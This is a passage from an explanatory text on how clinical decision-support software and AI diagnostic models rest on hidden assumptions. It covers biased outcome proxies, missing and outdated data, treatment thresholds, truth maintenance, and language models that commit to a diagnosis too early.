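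The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers simulated closing this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally sick. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

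Checking only the accuracy of the cost predictions would not have revealed the problem, because a given score meant roughly the same cost for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because doctors can record only the conditions they have diagnosed. However, blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

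Predicting cost made some sense, since one aim of these programmes is to save money. But they do so mainly by preventing emergencies, and total cost includes much else. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the original finding in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 84% without changes to the inputs or the training method. The definition of sepsis in Epic's first model was an assumption of the same kind.

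### What treatment the patient will receive

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues explain that patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. The low risk therefore applied to patients who received intensive care. A hospital that relied on the prediction to send a patient with asthma home would take away the treatment that had kept the risk low.

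The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, their AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers chose logistic regression. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem in a neural network, but rejected the networks because they could not tell what similar patterns the models had learned. For example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk of death if pregnant women had also received more aggressive care.

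Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed data from 14,199 of the project's patients, using a model that adds up a separate curve for each input and a few combined effects for pairs of inputs. A doctor can inspect each curve. The model was slightly more accurate than several less readable methods, and asthma again seemed to lower risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason, which nobody on the original project had noticed. An expert can remove the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raises risk, but the data are little help in deciding by how much, because most of the asthma patients had received intensive care.

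A prediction can also come true because it changes treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it treats only those a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops treating them. But these are the patients who would have benefited, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

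An invented example shows why the hospital might not notice. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 70% of the first group and 50% of the second survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, the figures are 70% and 30%. Under the new policy, the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the difference in survival between the groups has grown. The model appears to have improved, but 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months.

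Checking calibration would reveal that something had changed, since the model predicted 50% survival for a group in which 30% now survive. But calibration can also get worse when a model helps patients. If a warning leads a doctor to prevent a heart attack, the prediction turns out to be wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed treatment for anyone whose outcome depended on that treatment. Their proof covers a simple case, with a model that uses one yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. It does not show how often such harmful predictions occur in practice. To find out whether a model helps, they recommend a trial that gives it to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

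*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives a hypothetical example with a longer delay. ECMO is a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital might withhold it from patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant because a model puts their chance of survival below 10%. If ECMO later improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's data would not show the improvement, because none of them would have received the treatment.

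### What a missing value means

Intensive care units use the SOFA score to describe how badly a patient's organs are failing. It gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points. The points for the liver depend on bilirubin, a pigment that builds up in the blood when the liver works poorly. Bilirubin is the value most often missing from the score, according to *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*, usually because the clinician assumes it is normal and does not measure it. Researchers often give such patients 0 points for the liver, the same as for a normal result. A patient whose unmeasured bilirubin is really 4 mg/dL should have 2 points. In a patient with an infection, a rise of 2 points meets the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis.

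Whether it is reasonable to count a missing value as normal depends on why it is missing. *Association of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) components with mortality* did so for bilirubin, which doctors usually measure when they suspect a liver problem, but excluded patients with missing data for the other organs. *Using the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Common Data Model* (2025) describes a comparison of intensive care registries that used another severity score, APACHE II. The analysts counted missing values as normal for the NICE registry but used multiple imputation for the CCAA registry, where a value could be missing because a unit lacked the resources to measure it. Multiple imputation fills each gap many times with plausible values based on the rest of the data, then combines the results.

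A simple assumption about missing data can work better than a more complex method. *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* (2026) evaluated the updated SOFA score in patients, 27.7% of whom had no liver data on the first day. It replaced missing values with the patient's last result, or assumed they were normal if there was no earlier result. The score then distinguished patients who died from those who survived better than it did with multiple imputation. This is probably because doctors tend not to order a test when the patient seems well, so a missing result suggests that the patient is less ill. That inference fails in a hospital that has run out of test kits, because the result is missing for reasons unrelated to the patient's condition.

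Learned models can pick up assumptions from the way their data was recorded. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that someone had assumed it was normal. The data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. If a hospital connected its monitors to a model trained on this data, the model would receive real values in that range, such as 80, and these more accurate inputs could make its predictions worse.

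The updated SOFA score has written rules for missing values, according to *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress* (2026). For example, a reading from an oxygen sensor on the skin can replace a missing blood gas result. These rules make scores more consistent between hospitals, but a nurse still cannot tell a measured 0 from an assumed one unless the screen marks the difference.

### How current the data are

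Software often treats the last recorded value as the present one. *The SOFA score* notes that some researchers fill gaps this way, but that this does not work on the first day, when there is no earlier value. An old result can mislead when the patient's condition is changing quickly, as with the rising creatinine in the enoxaparin example. *A Human(e) Factor in Clinical Decision Support Systems* points out that glucose depends on the time of day and on whether the patient has just eaten. Even a recent value can therefore mislead if the software has no record of the meal.

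The data used to build a model also become outdated. In the pneumonia model, risk rises slightly at age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest this may be because many people in the 1990s retired at about 65, which could have changed their activity, their health insurance and how soon they saw a doctor. If so, a hospital using the model today would apply the retirement patterns of the 1990s to its patients.

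### How harms weigh against benefits

Even an accurate probability does not settle whether to treat. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a way to calculate the probability above which treatment is worthwhile. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) set out the derivation in *The threshold model revisited*. It assigns a utility, a number expressing how good an outcome is, to each of four situations:

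| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | U₁ | U₂ |
| Do not treat | U₃ | U₄ |

If p is the probability of disease, the expected utilities are:

treating = p × U₁ + (1 − p) × U₂

not treating = p × U₃ + (1 − p) × U₄

Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, U₁ − U₃, and let H be the harm of treating one who does not, U₄ − U₂. The two options are equally good when p × B = (1 − p) × H. Solving for p gives the treatment threshold:

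p = H ÷ (H + B)

Suppose a patient has a 15% probability of disease. If H is 1 and B is 9, the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%, and the software should recommend treatment. If H is 1 and B is 4, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, and it should recommend against treatment. The recommendations differ only because of a judgement about how much the treatment helps, yet the screen may show only "treat" or "do not treat".

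The formula also works in reverse, so a cut-off reveals the values behind it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 20%, but not if it were lower. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Nixon and colleagues recommend this approach when doctors cannot put numbers on harms and benefits. In one of their examples, a healthy woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and her chance of developing symptoms is about 6%. Antibiotics are worthwhile only if failing to treat her would be at least 16 times as bad as treating her unnecessarily. They doubt that it would be and suggest waiting.

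Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the original formula can count the same harm twice when the disease is defined by the event that treatment should prevent, such as another blood clot. In these cases, they propose comparing the patient's risk of that event with a threshold equal to the risk of harm from treatment divided by the proportion of events it prevents. If a blood thinner causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of new clots, a patient who considers a bleed and a clot equally bad should take it if her risk of a clot is above 2.5%. If she considers a bleed twice as bad, her threshold is 5%. Many guidelines classify a five-year risk of recurrence as high above 30% and low at 3% or less, but Djulbegovic and colleagues could not tell how anyone had calculated these limits.

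Pauker and Kassirer added a third option, ordering another test, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They set one threshold above which to test and a higher one above which to treat without testing. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of treatment.

### What a clinician can check at the bedside

Clinicians can detect some of these assumptions from what they know about the patient, if the screen shows the inputs. To detect others, they need documents from the developer or the hospital.

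| Assumption | What a clinician could notice | What the documents need to state |
|---|---|---|
| Similar patients | The patient is pregnant, much older or otherwise unusual | Who was in the data and how common the disease was |
| Predicted outcome | Little, unless the screen names the outcome | The exact outcome and how the developer measured it |
| Treatment | The planned care differs from usual care | What treatment past patients received |
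| Missing values | A test has no result, or nobody ordered it | What value the software uses instead |
| Current data | A result is old, or the patient has changed since | How long the software accepts each result, and the years the model's data cover |
| Harms and benefits | The advice conflicts with what the patient wants | The cut-off and the reasons for choosing it |

Missing and outdated values are the easiest to catch, because a doctor or nurse often knows why a test has no result or what has happened since the last one. The asthma rule is harder to catch because a doctor who saw only a low score might take it as good news, though they would probably object if they saw "asthma lowers risk". The developer would need to explain in the documentation that the low risk depended on intensive care.

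Clinicians are unlikely to notice from individual patients that a score predicts a poorly chosen outcome. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, primary care doctors received information about patients above the 55th percentile of the score and considered whether to enrol them in the programme. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the comparison does not isolate the doctors' judgement. A doctor who knew that the score predicted cost could at least ask whether a patient had cost little because she was well or because she had gone without care.

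## How do a system's assumptions change as a case unfolds?

A doctor who admits a patient may have little more than the patient's account, an old blood test and a suspicion about the cause. Examination findings, new results and the response to treatment arrive over the following hours or days. The system's early advice therefore rests on assumptions, some of which are later confirmed or replaced. For example, a negative pregnancy test confirms the assumption that a patient is not pregnant, while a new creatinine result replaces the assumption that the old one still holds. Other assumptions carry over from step to step because no test bears on them, and the advice looks the same as if someone had checked them.

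### The Ventilator Manager

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics, gave advice for one moment in an illness. A doctor could restart it with new facts, but it then lost the results of the first consultation. *Extensions to the Rule-Based Formalism for a Monitoring Task*, by Fagan, Kunz and colleagues, describes the Ventilator Manager, a program from the end of that decade that followed patients over time. It monitored people recovering from heart surgery at a San Francisco hospital, most of whom needed a machine to help them breathe, and received more than 30 measurements every two to ten minutes.

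Many of the program's rules used terms such as "acceptable" instead of numbers. The rule for a stable circulation, for example, required an acceptable heart rate and blood pressure, and other rules set the acceptable range according to how the patient was breathing. While the ventilator did all the breathing, the acceptable range for carbon dioxide in the patient's breath was 28 to 42. When staff disconnected the ventilator and gave the patient a T-piece, a tube that only supplies oxygen, the program raised the upper limit, because patients breathing for themselves clear less carbon dioxide. This one change updated the assumption about what was normal in every rule that used it.

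This worked only if the program had the correct mode. Its designers did not want it to interrupt nurses with questions, so it inferred the mode from the data. In one case it printed "SYSTEM ASSUMES PATIENT STARTING T-PIECE" at 18:10, and minutes later it began warning that the patient was breathing too little. A nurse who could see that the patient was still on the machine would have known from the first message why the warning was wrong.

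The program also limited how long it relied on a measurement. For example, it treated a breathing rate as unknown after 15 minutes. That is more cautious than counting a missing value as normal, as many researchers do with the SOFA score. When advice depended on something the program could not measure, the program printed the condition so that the doctor could check it. It might suggest a trial of the T-piece if the patient was awake, the heart tracing was stable and there was enough oxygen in the blood.

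Fagan and colleagues also considered how the program should handle a suggestion that nobody had yet acted on. It could keep the suggestion until a rule cancelled it, much as clinicians tend to continue a recent treatment even when the situation has changed, or it could work out the suggestion afresh from each new set of data. A kept suggestion may rest on reasons that no longer apply, but starting afresh can make the advice flip when one reading moves slightly across a limit.

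The laboratory needed 20 to 30 minutes to analyse a blood gas sample, and by then staff might have changed the mode of ventilation. When the result arrived, the program could not return to the time of the sample and redo the conclusions it had drawn since. To do that, it would have needed a record of what each conclusion depended on.

### Default reasoning

In classical logic, a new fact never cancels a conclusion. Whatever follows from three facts still follows when someone adds a fourth. Medicine does not work like this, and in the late 1970s several researchers looked for a logic that would allow a program to change its mind. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed one of the best known, which appeared as a journal article in 1980. Its basic unit is a default rule, which can be written like this:

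a result is on file : M the result is current / the result is current

The rule applies if the part before the colon is established and nothing known contradicts the middle part, where M means "it is consistent to assume". The program can then draw the conclusion in the last part. For example, if a creatinine result is on file and there is no evidence that it is out of date, the program may treat it as current, but it must give up that conclusion when such evidence arrives. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic because new facts can remove earlier conclusions.

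Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default*, surveyed several kinds of default, and at least three of them are common in clinical software:

- A default value fills a gap. The software counts an unmeasured bilirubin as normal.
- The closed-world assumption treats whatever is not in the record as false. If the record lists no penicillin allergy, the software concludes that the patient has none.
- The frame default treats things as unchanged unless something is known to have changed them. Last week's creatinine still describes the kidneys, and a diagnosis in an old letter still applies.

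These defaults fail for different reasons. The closed-world assumption about allergies fails if nobody asked the patient, however recent the record is. The frame default becomes less safe as time passes. It would be more useful to show the doctor that nobody has recorded an answer about allergies, or that the creatinine result is two days old, than to merely list "assumptions".

### Truth maintenance and a withdrawn dose

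Default logic defines which conclusions a program should give up, and a truth maintenance system is the part of the program that finds them. Jon Doyle's 1979 version stores the reasons for each conclusion and marks it as believed or not believed. It keeps one consistent set of beliefs at a time and traces back through the reasons when it meets a contradiction. The system in *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) instead labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds.

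In a hypothetical case, a 34-year-old woman with diabetes who weighs 70 kg comes into hospital with a kidney infection. Her last creatinine, from two days ago, was 0.9 mg/dL, which gives a clearance of about 97 mL/min by the Cockcroft-Gault equation. The system proposes 750 mg of levofloxacin once a day, assuming by default that the creatinine is current and that she is not pregnant. Both assumptions matter because the kidneys clear this antibiotic and doctors generally avoid it in pregnancy.

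| Conclusion | Assumptions it rests on |
|---|---|
| Clearance is 97 mL/min | Creatinine is current |
| Continue her usual dose of metformin, a diabetes drug | Creatinine is current |
| Give levofloxacin 750 mg once a day | Creatinine is current; not pregnant |
| An abdominal X-ray is acceptable | Not pregnant |
| Take blood cultures because she has a fever | None |

The laboratory then reports a creatinine of 2.4 mg/dL from this morning. The system proceeds as follows:

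1. It records that "creatinine is current" contradicts an established fact. de Kleer calls a contradictory set of assumptions a "nogood".
2. It removes every label that contains this assumption.
3. It withdraws the conclusions that have no label left, which are the clearance, the metformin dose and the levofloxacin dose. The X-ray and the blood cultures stand.
4. It tells the doctor that it has withdrawn the levofloxacin dose because the creatinine was out of date, and that the metformin advice depended on the same result.
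5. It calculates again from the new result.

Her new clearance is about 36 mL/min, and the usual levofloxacin dose at that level is 750 mg every 48 hours. But like the earlier enoxaparin dose, this dose assumes that her creatinine has stopped rising, so the system should add "creatinine is steady" to its label.

The method helps most with the metformin entry. A doctor who sees the new creatinine will probably think of the antibiotic she is prescribing, but may not remember that yesterday's advice about metformin used the old value.

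A pregnancy test would settle the other assumption. If it is negative, "not pregnant" becomes a finding and the system removes it from the labels. If it is positive, the system withdraws the levofloxacin and the X-ray. Before the result arrives, a system of de Kleer's type can work out both possibilities and show them side by side, for instance levofloxacin if she is not pregnant and ceftriaxone if she is. De Kleer wanted this for problems such as finding faults in electronic circuits, where a program has to compare incompatible explanations of the same measurements.

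The same ability helps when the new result may itself be wrong. Suppose the system also treats "this sample came from this patient" as an assumption. The result of 2.4 then shows only that the old value can't still be current if the sample is hers. Either her kidneys have got worse or someone mixed up the tubes. The system can't determine which by logic alone, but a doctor can order another sample and will probably reduce the dose in the meantime.

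Truth maintenance can withdraw only what somebody has declared to be an assumption. If programmers build steady creatinine into the equation without declaring it, the system cannot include it in a label or withdraw it when a new result contradicts it. If a nurse gave the larger dose an hour before the system withdrew that advice, the system has to alert someone as well as correct the screen. The number of possible combinations also doubles with each yes-or-no assumption, so ten assumptions give 1,024 combinations, and designers have to decide which assumptions are worth tracking.

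Tools built on arguments for and against each option can update in a similar way. Glasspool, Fox and colleagues report in *Argumentation in Decision Support for Medical Care Planning for Patients and Clinicians* that REACT, a care planner for women with a high genetic risk of breast or ovarian cancer, recalculates its arguments whenever the user changes the plan.

### Updating a probability instead

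Many diagnostic programs update the probability of each disease with each finding instead of keeping a list of assumptions. Suppose such a program starts with a 10% probability that the woman has an acute kidney injury, or odds of 1 to 9. If a creatinine of 2.4 has a likelihood ratio of 90, the odds become 10 to 1 and the probability rises to 91%. The program can then recommend the lower dose of levofloxacin.

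The doctor gets the same new recommendation but learns less about why it changed. She sees that a kidney injury has become much more likely, but not that the earlier dose and the metformin advice both relied on an out-of-date result. Yesterday's metformin advice stays on the screen unless the program recalculates all its recommendations.

Probabilities handle weak evidence better than a truth maintenance system does. A creatinine of 1.1 instead of 0.9 makes a kidney injury slightly more likely without contradicting anything. A truth maintenance system has no natural way to express "slightly", so someone has to choose a cut-off. A program could use both methods, updating its probabilities while keeping a list of the assumptions behind each calculation.

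### Decision2Care

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, a system that records a probability for every option it considers. It chooses examinations and tests for emergency patients, reads the results and settles on a diagnosis, but writes no text. A learned model called Jev, from TypeSafe AI, answers two kinds of question, which the researchers call typed decisions. It either divides probability among named options, such as possible next actions or diagnoses, or gives the probability that a statement is true, for example that the patient needs a particular blood test now.

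A separate program, the controller, applies fixed rules to the answers. It carries out the most probable action and orders a test if the test's probability is at least 0.5. It then adds the result to the patient's file and submits the next question. The work-up ends when "final diagnosis" is the most probable action, when no other actions remain, or after 30 actions. The system saves each question, the information available then, the probabilities and the rule applied.

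The researchers tested it on the records of 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. They compared it with MIRA-v2, an agent in which a language model requests tests and writes out its reasoning. They ran MIRA-v2 with three language models.

| System | Mean accuracy | Median time per case | Cost of 546 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | 86.5% | 2.2 s | $1.31 |
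| MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 92.7 s | $20.50 |
| MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | 89.9% | 92.4 s | $69.10 |
| MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 100.1 s | $79.70 |

Decision2Care was significantly less accurate than the agent with GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 5. More than half of the gap came from cholecystitis (gallbladder inflammation), which Decision2Care often coded as gallstones without inflammation. With two other models in place of Jev, Decision2Care reached 85.9% and 87.2% accuracy overall and did better on cholecystitis both times, so the method probably did not cause the gap.

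In an earlier study, four physicians correctly diagnosed 77.6% of 290 admissions from the same benchmark. Decision2Care's accuracy, adjusted to the same mix of diseases, was 84.6%. The physicians had to question a simulated patient, whereas Decision2Care received the written history. Some of these histories described what had happened in the emergency department, but Decision2Care's adjusted accuracy was also 84.6% in the benchmark cases whose histories did not.

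#### The patient without a gallbladder

One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after having their gallbladder removed for acute cholecystitis. The cause was a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. From the history alone, Decision2Care gave cholecystitis a probability of 0.89 and pulmonary embolism 0.05. The probability of an embolism rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after one of the chest, and the system reached the correct diagnosis in all five runs.

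The chest scan multiplied the odds of an embolism by about 29. A reviewer can see from the record that this scan mattered most and that the system continued the work-up after an abdominal scan was inconclusive. Bao and colleagues chose the case partly because the diagnosis changed so much, so it is not typical. Across all admissions, the correct disease ranked first in 71.4% of runs on the history alone and in 93.3% after the work-up. The tests corrected a wrong leading diagnosis in about 124 cases per run and displaced a correct one in about four.

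The first probability is troubling because the system put ordinary cholecystitis far ahead of every other diagnosis, even though the history contained the fact that should have ruled it out. Bao and colleagues point out that the history named cholecystitis as the reason for the operation. The model seems to have treated a past diagnosis as a present one, which is an example of the frame default. A rule-based system with truth maintenance could have listed "the gallbladder is present" as an assumption under cholecystitis and withdrawn the diagnosis as soon as the operation was recorded. Decision2Care instead reduced the probability as scans arrived. The final answer was right, but the record doesn't identify the assumption that failed, and without the chest scan that assumption might have gone uncorrected.

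#### Removing a result and running the case again

Because a work-up takes seconds, the researchers could delete one source of information from the completed file and ask the system for the diagnosis again. Removing CT reports lowered accuracy by 24.4 percentage points in 303 patients who had them, and removing ultrasound reports lowered it by 16.4 points in 146 patients. Lipase and amylase are enzymes that rise when the pancreas is inflamed. Removing these results lowered accuracy by 54.1 points in the 37 patients with pancreatitis who had them. Removing routine blood tests, the physical examination or the vital signs changed overall accuracy by 1.3 points or less.

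Deleting a result and checking whether the diagnosis changes gives stronger evidence that the system relied on that result than a written explanation that mentions it. This test can still mislead when two sources contain the same information. If both the examination and the CT report point to appendicitis, deleting either may not change the diagnosis, even though the system used both.

The researchers also checked whether the system became less confident when it had less evidence. After each work-up, the system estimated the probability that its diagnosis was correct, and the researchers proposed sending cases below 0.70 to a clinician. With the full record, about half the cases stayed above this limit. When the researchers withheld the history and repeated the work-up, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 59.4%, and 35.1% of cases stayed above the limit. When they replaced the decisive results with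 normal ones, accuracy fell to 22.2%, and only 4.2% of cases stayed above it. The limit would therefore send most cases with misleading evidence to a clinician, though about one in six of the diagnoses above it in that test was wrong.

#### Four confident errors

In the main run, 265 of the 269 diagnoses with confidence above the limit were correct. The four incorrect diagnoses all concerned the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas. In each, confidence jumped from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85 when one imaging report arrived.

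| Recorded diagnosis | Decision2Care's diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Pancreatitis caused by gallstones | Acute cholecystitis |
| Cholecystitis | Gallstones without cholecystitis |
| Cholecystitis | Bile duct obstruction |
| Cholecystitis | Blood in the abdominal cavity |

Without the report, the system reached the recorded diagnosis in three of the four cases. The exception was the patient with pancreatitis, whose ultrasound report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis". The system had never ordered pancreatic enzyme tests. When the researchers added the patient's lipase result, the diagnosis stayed the same but the confidence dropped to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a clinician. A doctor who saw that the lipase test was missing could have requested it.

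It is doubtful that the system made an error with the patient who had blood in the abdomen. The CT scan, taken the day after surgeons removed the gallbladder, did show bleeding. The hospital had recorded the disease that led to the operation, so its diagnosis and the system's answer concerned different problems.

#### Treatment and the risk of death

Decision2Care also selects drugs, and its record of this step comes closer to showing what failed, because a reviewer can see which fact ruled out each rejected drug. For a patient with appendicitis, the system first chose metronidazole with ceftriaxone. A check flagged ceftriaxone because the patient had a recorded allergy to cefaclor, a related antibiotic. The check then flagged a second choice, cefazolin, and finally passed metronidazole with ciprofloxacin. Across 355 admissions, a language model compared the orders with guidelines and judged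 88.2% of Decision2Care's drug decisions adherent, compared with 81.4% for the care the hospital documented on the first day.

The system can also estimate the risk of death step by step. In one woman with bleeding in the brain, the estimate rose from 0.55 to 0.79 after a CT report. In a man with the same condition, it fell from 0.60 to 0.08 after the system read that he was awake, oriented and following commands. On 72 selected cases, the system ranked patients by risk about as well as three intensive care clinicians, after reading about half of the records the clinicians had. Bao and colleagues warn that such a prediction may partly reflect doctors' decisions to limit treatment. A high estimate could then contain an assumption about the care the patient will receive, as the pneumonia model's low risk estimate for patients with asthma did.

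#### What the probabilities leave hidden

The record contains the information the model had at each step and the answer it gave, but not the reason for that answer. To find out why cholecystitis stood at 0.89, a reviewer would have to experiment, for example by deleting the word from the history and running the model again.

The controller acted on the model's answer to a question about the next action. The researchers obtained the displayed differential diagnosis by asking the same model a separate question about the same file, so this list of diseases did not drive the work-up. In the cases they illustrate, the final diagnosis followed the list closely. The list is therefore a plausible account of the work-up, but it may not reflect every step faithfully.

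The list also contains only the 12 diseases under study and "other", so it cannot name any other disease. The researchers did not establish that the confidence scores are calibrated. A score of 0.70 separated safer diagnoses from riskier ones in these records, but another hospital would need to set its own limit. The study used records of patients whom doctors had already investigated, so it does not show whether clinicians would read the record or make better decisions with it.

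### Language models that settle too early

A language model produces each answer from the text of the conversation so far, without a separate list of assumptions, so an early guess can influence everything that follows. *MTDiag* (2026) illustrates this with a patient whose persistent headache is caused by giant cell arteritis, a serious inflammation of the arteries. One examiner asks about a tender scalp, pain on chewing and loss of vision, and finds the disease. The other suspects migraine at once and asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history. The answers to these questions cannot contradict the first guess, and the examiner diagnoses a tension headache.

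Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on six tasks, such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems. A simulated user revealed the instructions for each task in pieces, at most one per turn. Average performance was 65%, compared with about 90% when the models received the full instructions at the start. The models could still often solve the tasks on a good run, but their results varied much more between runs. They tended to fill gaps with assumptions, propose a full solution too soon and then rely on it after new information had made it wrong. None of the tasks was medical, and real users can object to a bad answer in ways the simulated user did not.

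Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to 1,035 medical cases and 11 models in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*. In one condition, the model received the diagnostic question first and then the case in pieces. It was told to wait until it had enough information to answer, and it could change its answer later. In another, it received the question only at the end. When the question came first, models gave more than 55% of their answers within the first two turns. The table shows accuracy on the largest set of cases.

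| Model | Whole case at once | First answer, question shown first | Final answer, question shown first | Question shown last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| Med42-v2-70B, a medical model | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |

The two newer commercial models mostly recovered by the end, unlike the models Laban and Hayashi tested a year earlier. The older medical model recovered only partly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also delayed answering more often. When the question came first, it never answered in 21.7% of these cases, and its 93.2% figure excludes them. The practical risk with the newer models is that a clinician acts on the first answer before the rest of the results are in.

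Laboratory results were especially likely to make the model answer early, even when it had instructions to wait. Fang and colleagues found that delaying such striking evidence prevented accuracy from falling by up to 23.3%. Hospitals can hardly delay blood results for this purpose, but doctors can wait before asking the model their question, which also helped.

Other medical studies from 2026 also found that models often stop before they reach the limit of their ability. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) took cases in which a model had submitted a wrong diagnosis too early and showed it the evidence it had not waited for. The models then ranked the right disease first in 49.2% to 78.4% of these cases, depending on the model. Models can also fail in the opposite way, by continuing without ever reaching a diagnosis. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) presents four typical errors from simulated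 consultations, and in three of them the model kept asking questions or followed a side issue and never reached a diagnosis. In the fourth, it fixed on an attractive diagnosis and considered only the findings that supported it.

Scores also decline in real conversations with patients. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on patients' first questions and 59.0 on their next ones, while GPT-4o's score fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-up questions may be harder, so early assumptions may not explain the whole drop.

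The problem is smaller in newer models but has not gone away. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), which did not use medical tasks, accuracy fell by up to about 30% when users changed what they wanted during a conversation. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 both did worse as the changes became more complex. Retrieving information before answering does not solve the problem either, according to *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026). Some of the models it tested found the right evidence but failed to use it in later turns. But at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn accuracy, so the weakness is not inevitable, and stronger models have been released since these tests.

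The same study found that gathering the whole conversation into one message could close the gap completely for some retrieval methods. A doctor can do this by opening a new conversation and entering all the current facts. The model then starts without its earlier guesses, much as MYCIN did after a restart. It also has no record of the advice it based on them, so a doctor who has already ordered a drug or cancelled a scan because of that advice has to remember to reconsider the decision.

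## How do knowledge-based systems show their reasoning?

A system whose medical logic was written by people can display the same rules it runs. Its explanations can therefore accurately show how it reached a conclusion but still fail to convince, because the program may contain a rule whose reason only its author knows. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to add those reasons, and the objections to them, to the program.

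### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

MYCIN, the Stanford antibiotic program, worked backwards from goals. To choose a drug, it needed to know the organism, so it tried every rule that could help identify the organism. When a rule needed a fact that no other rule could supply, MYCIN asked the doctor. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN recorded this search in a "history tree", which listed each goal, the rules tried for it and the reason any rule had failed. If the doctor typed WHY, MYCIN moved up the tree from its question to the goal behind it, while HOW moved it down to the evidence for a conclusion.

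In one example, MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established, including the result of a gram stain (a standard dye test) and the organism's ability to grow with or without oxygen. It then shows Rule 37, which states that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to a family of bacteria common in the gut. The doctor types WHY again, and MYCIN explains that Rule 3 uses the category to identify the organism. When she asks HOW it established the oxygen finding, it cites Rule 27. When she asks about the gram stain, it cites her answer to question 11.

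These answers were faithful because MYCIN generated the English text from the rules it ran, so changing a rule also changed the explanation. MYCIN's explanation of how it selected rules was less reliable, because programmers had written it separately into the explanation routines and had to update it by hand if they changed the selection method.

A trace could also reveal an assumption. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of Clancey's 1983 article, shows a meningitis consultation in which the doctor says the patient is not a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. From this answer MYCIN concludes with certainty that the patient's immune system is not suppressed, and then that he has not received corticosteroids, which suppress it. The consultation includes no question about steroids. A doctor who had forgotten the patient's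 steroid tablets could find the mistake by asking how MYCIN had ruled them out, but only if she thought to ask.

### What the rules left out

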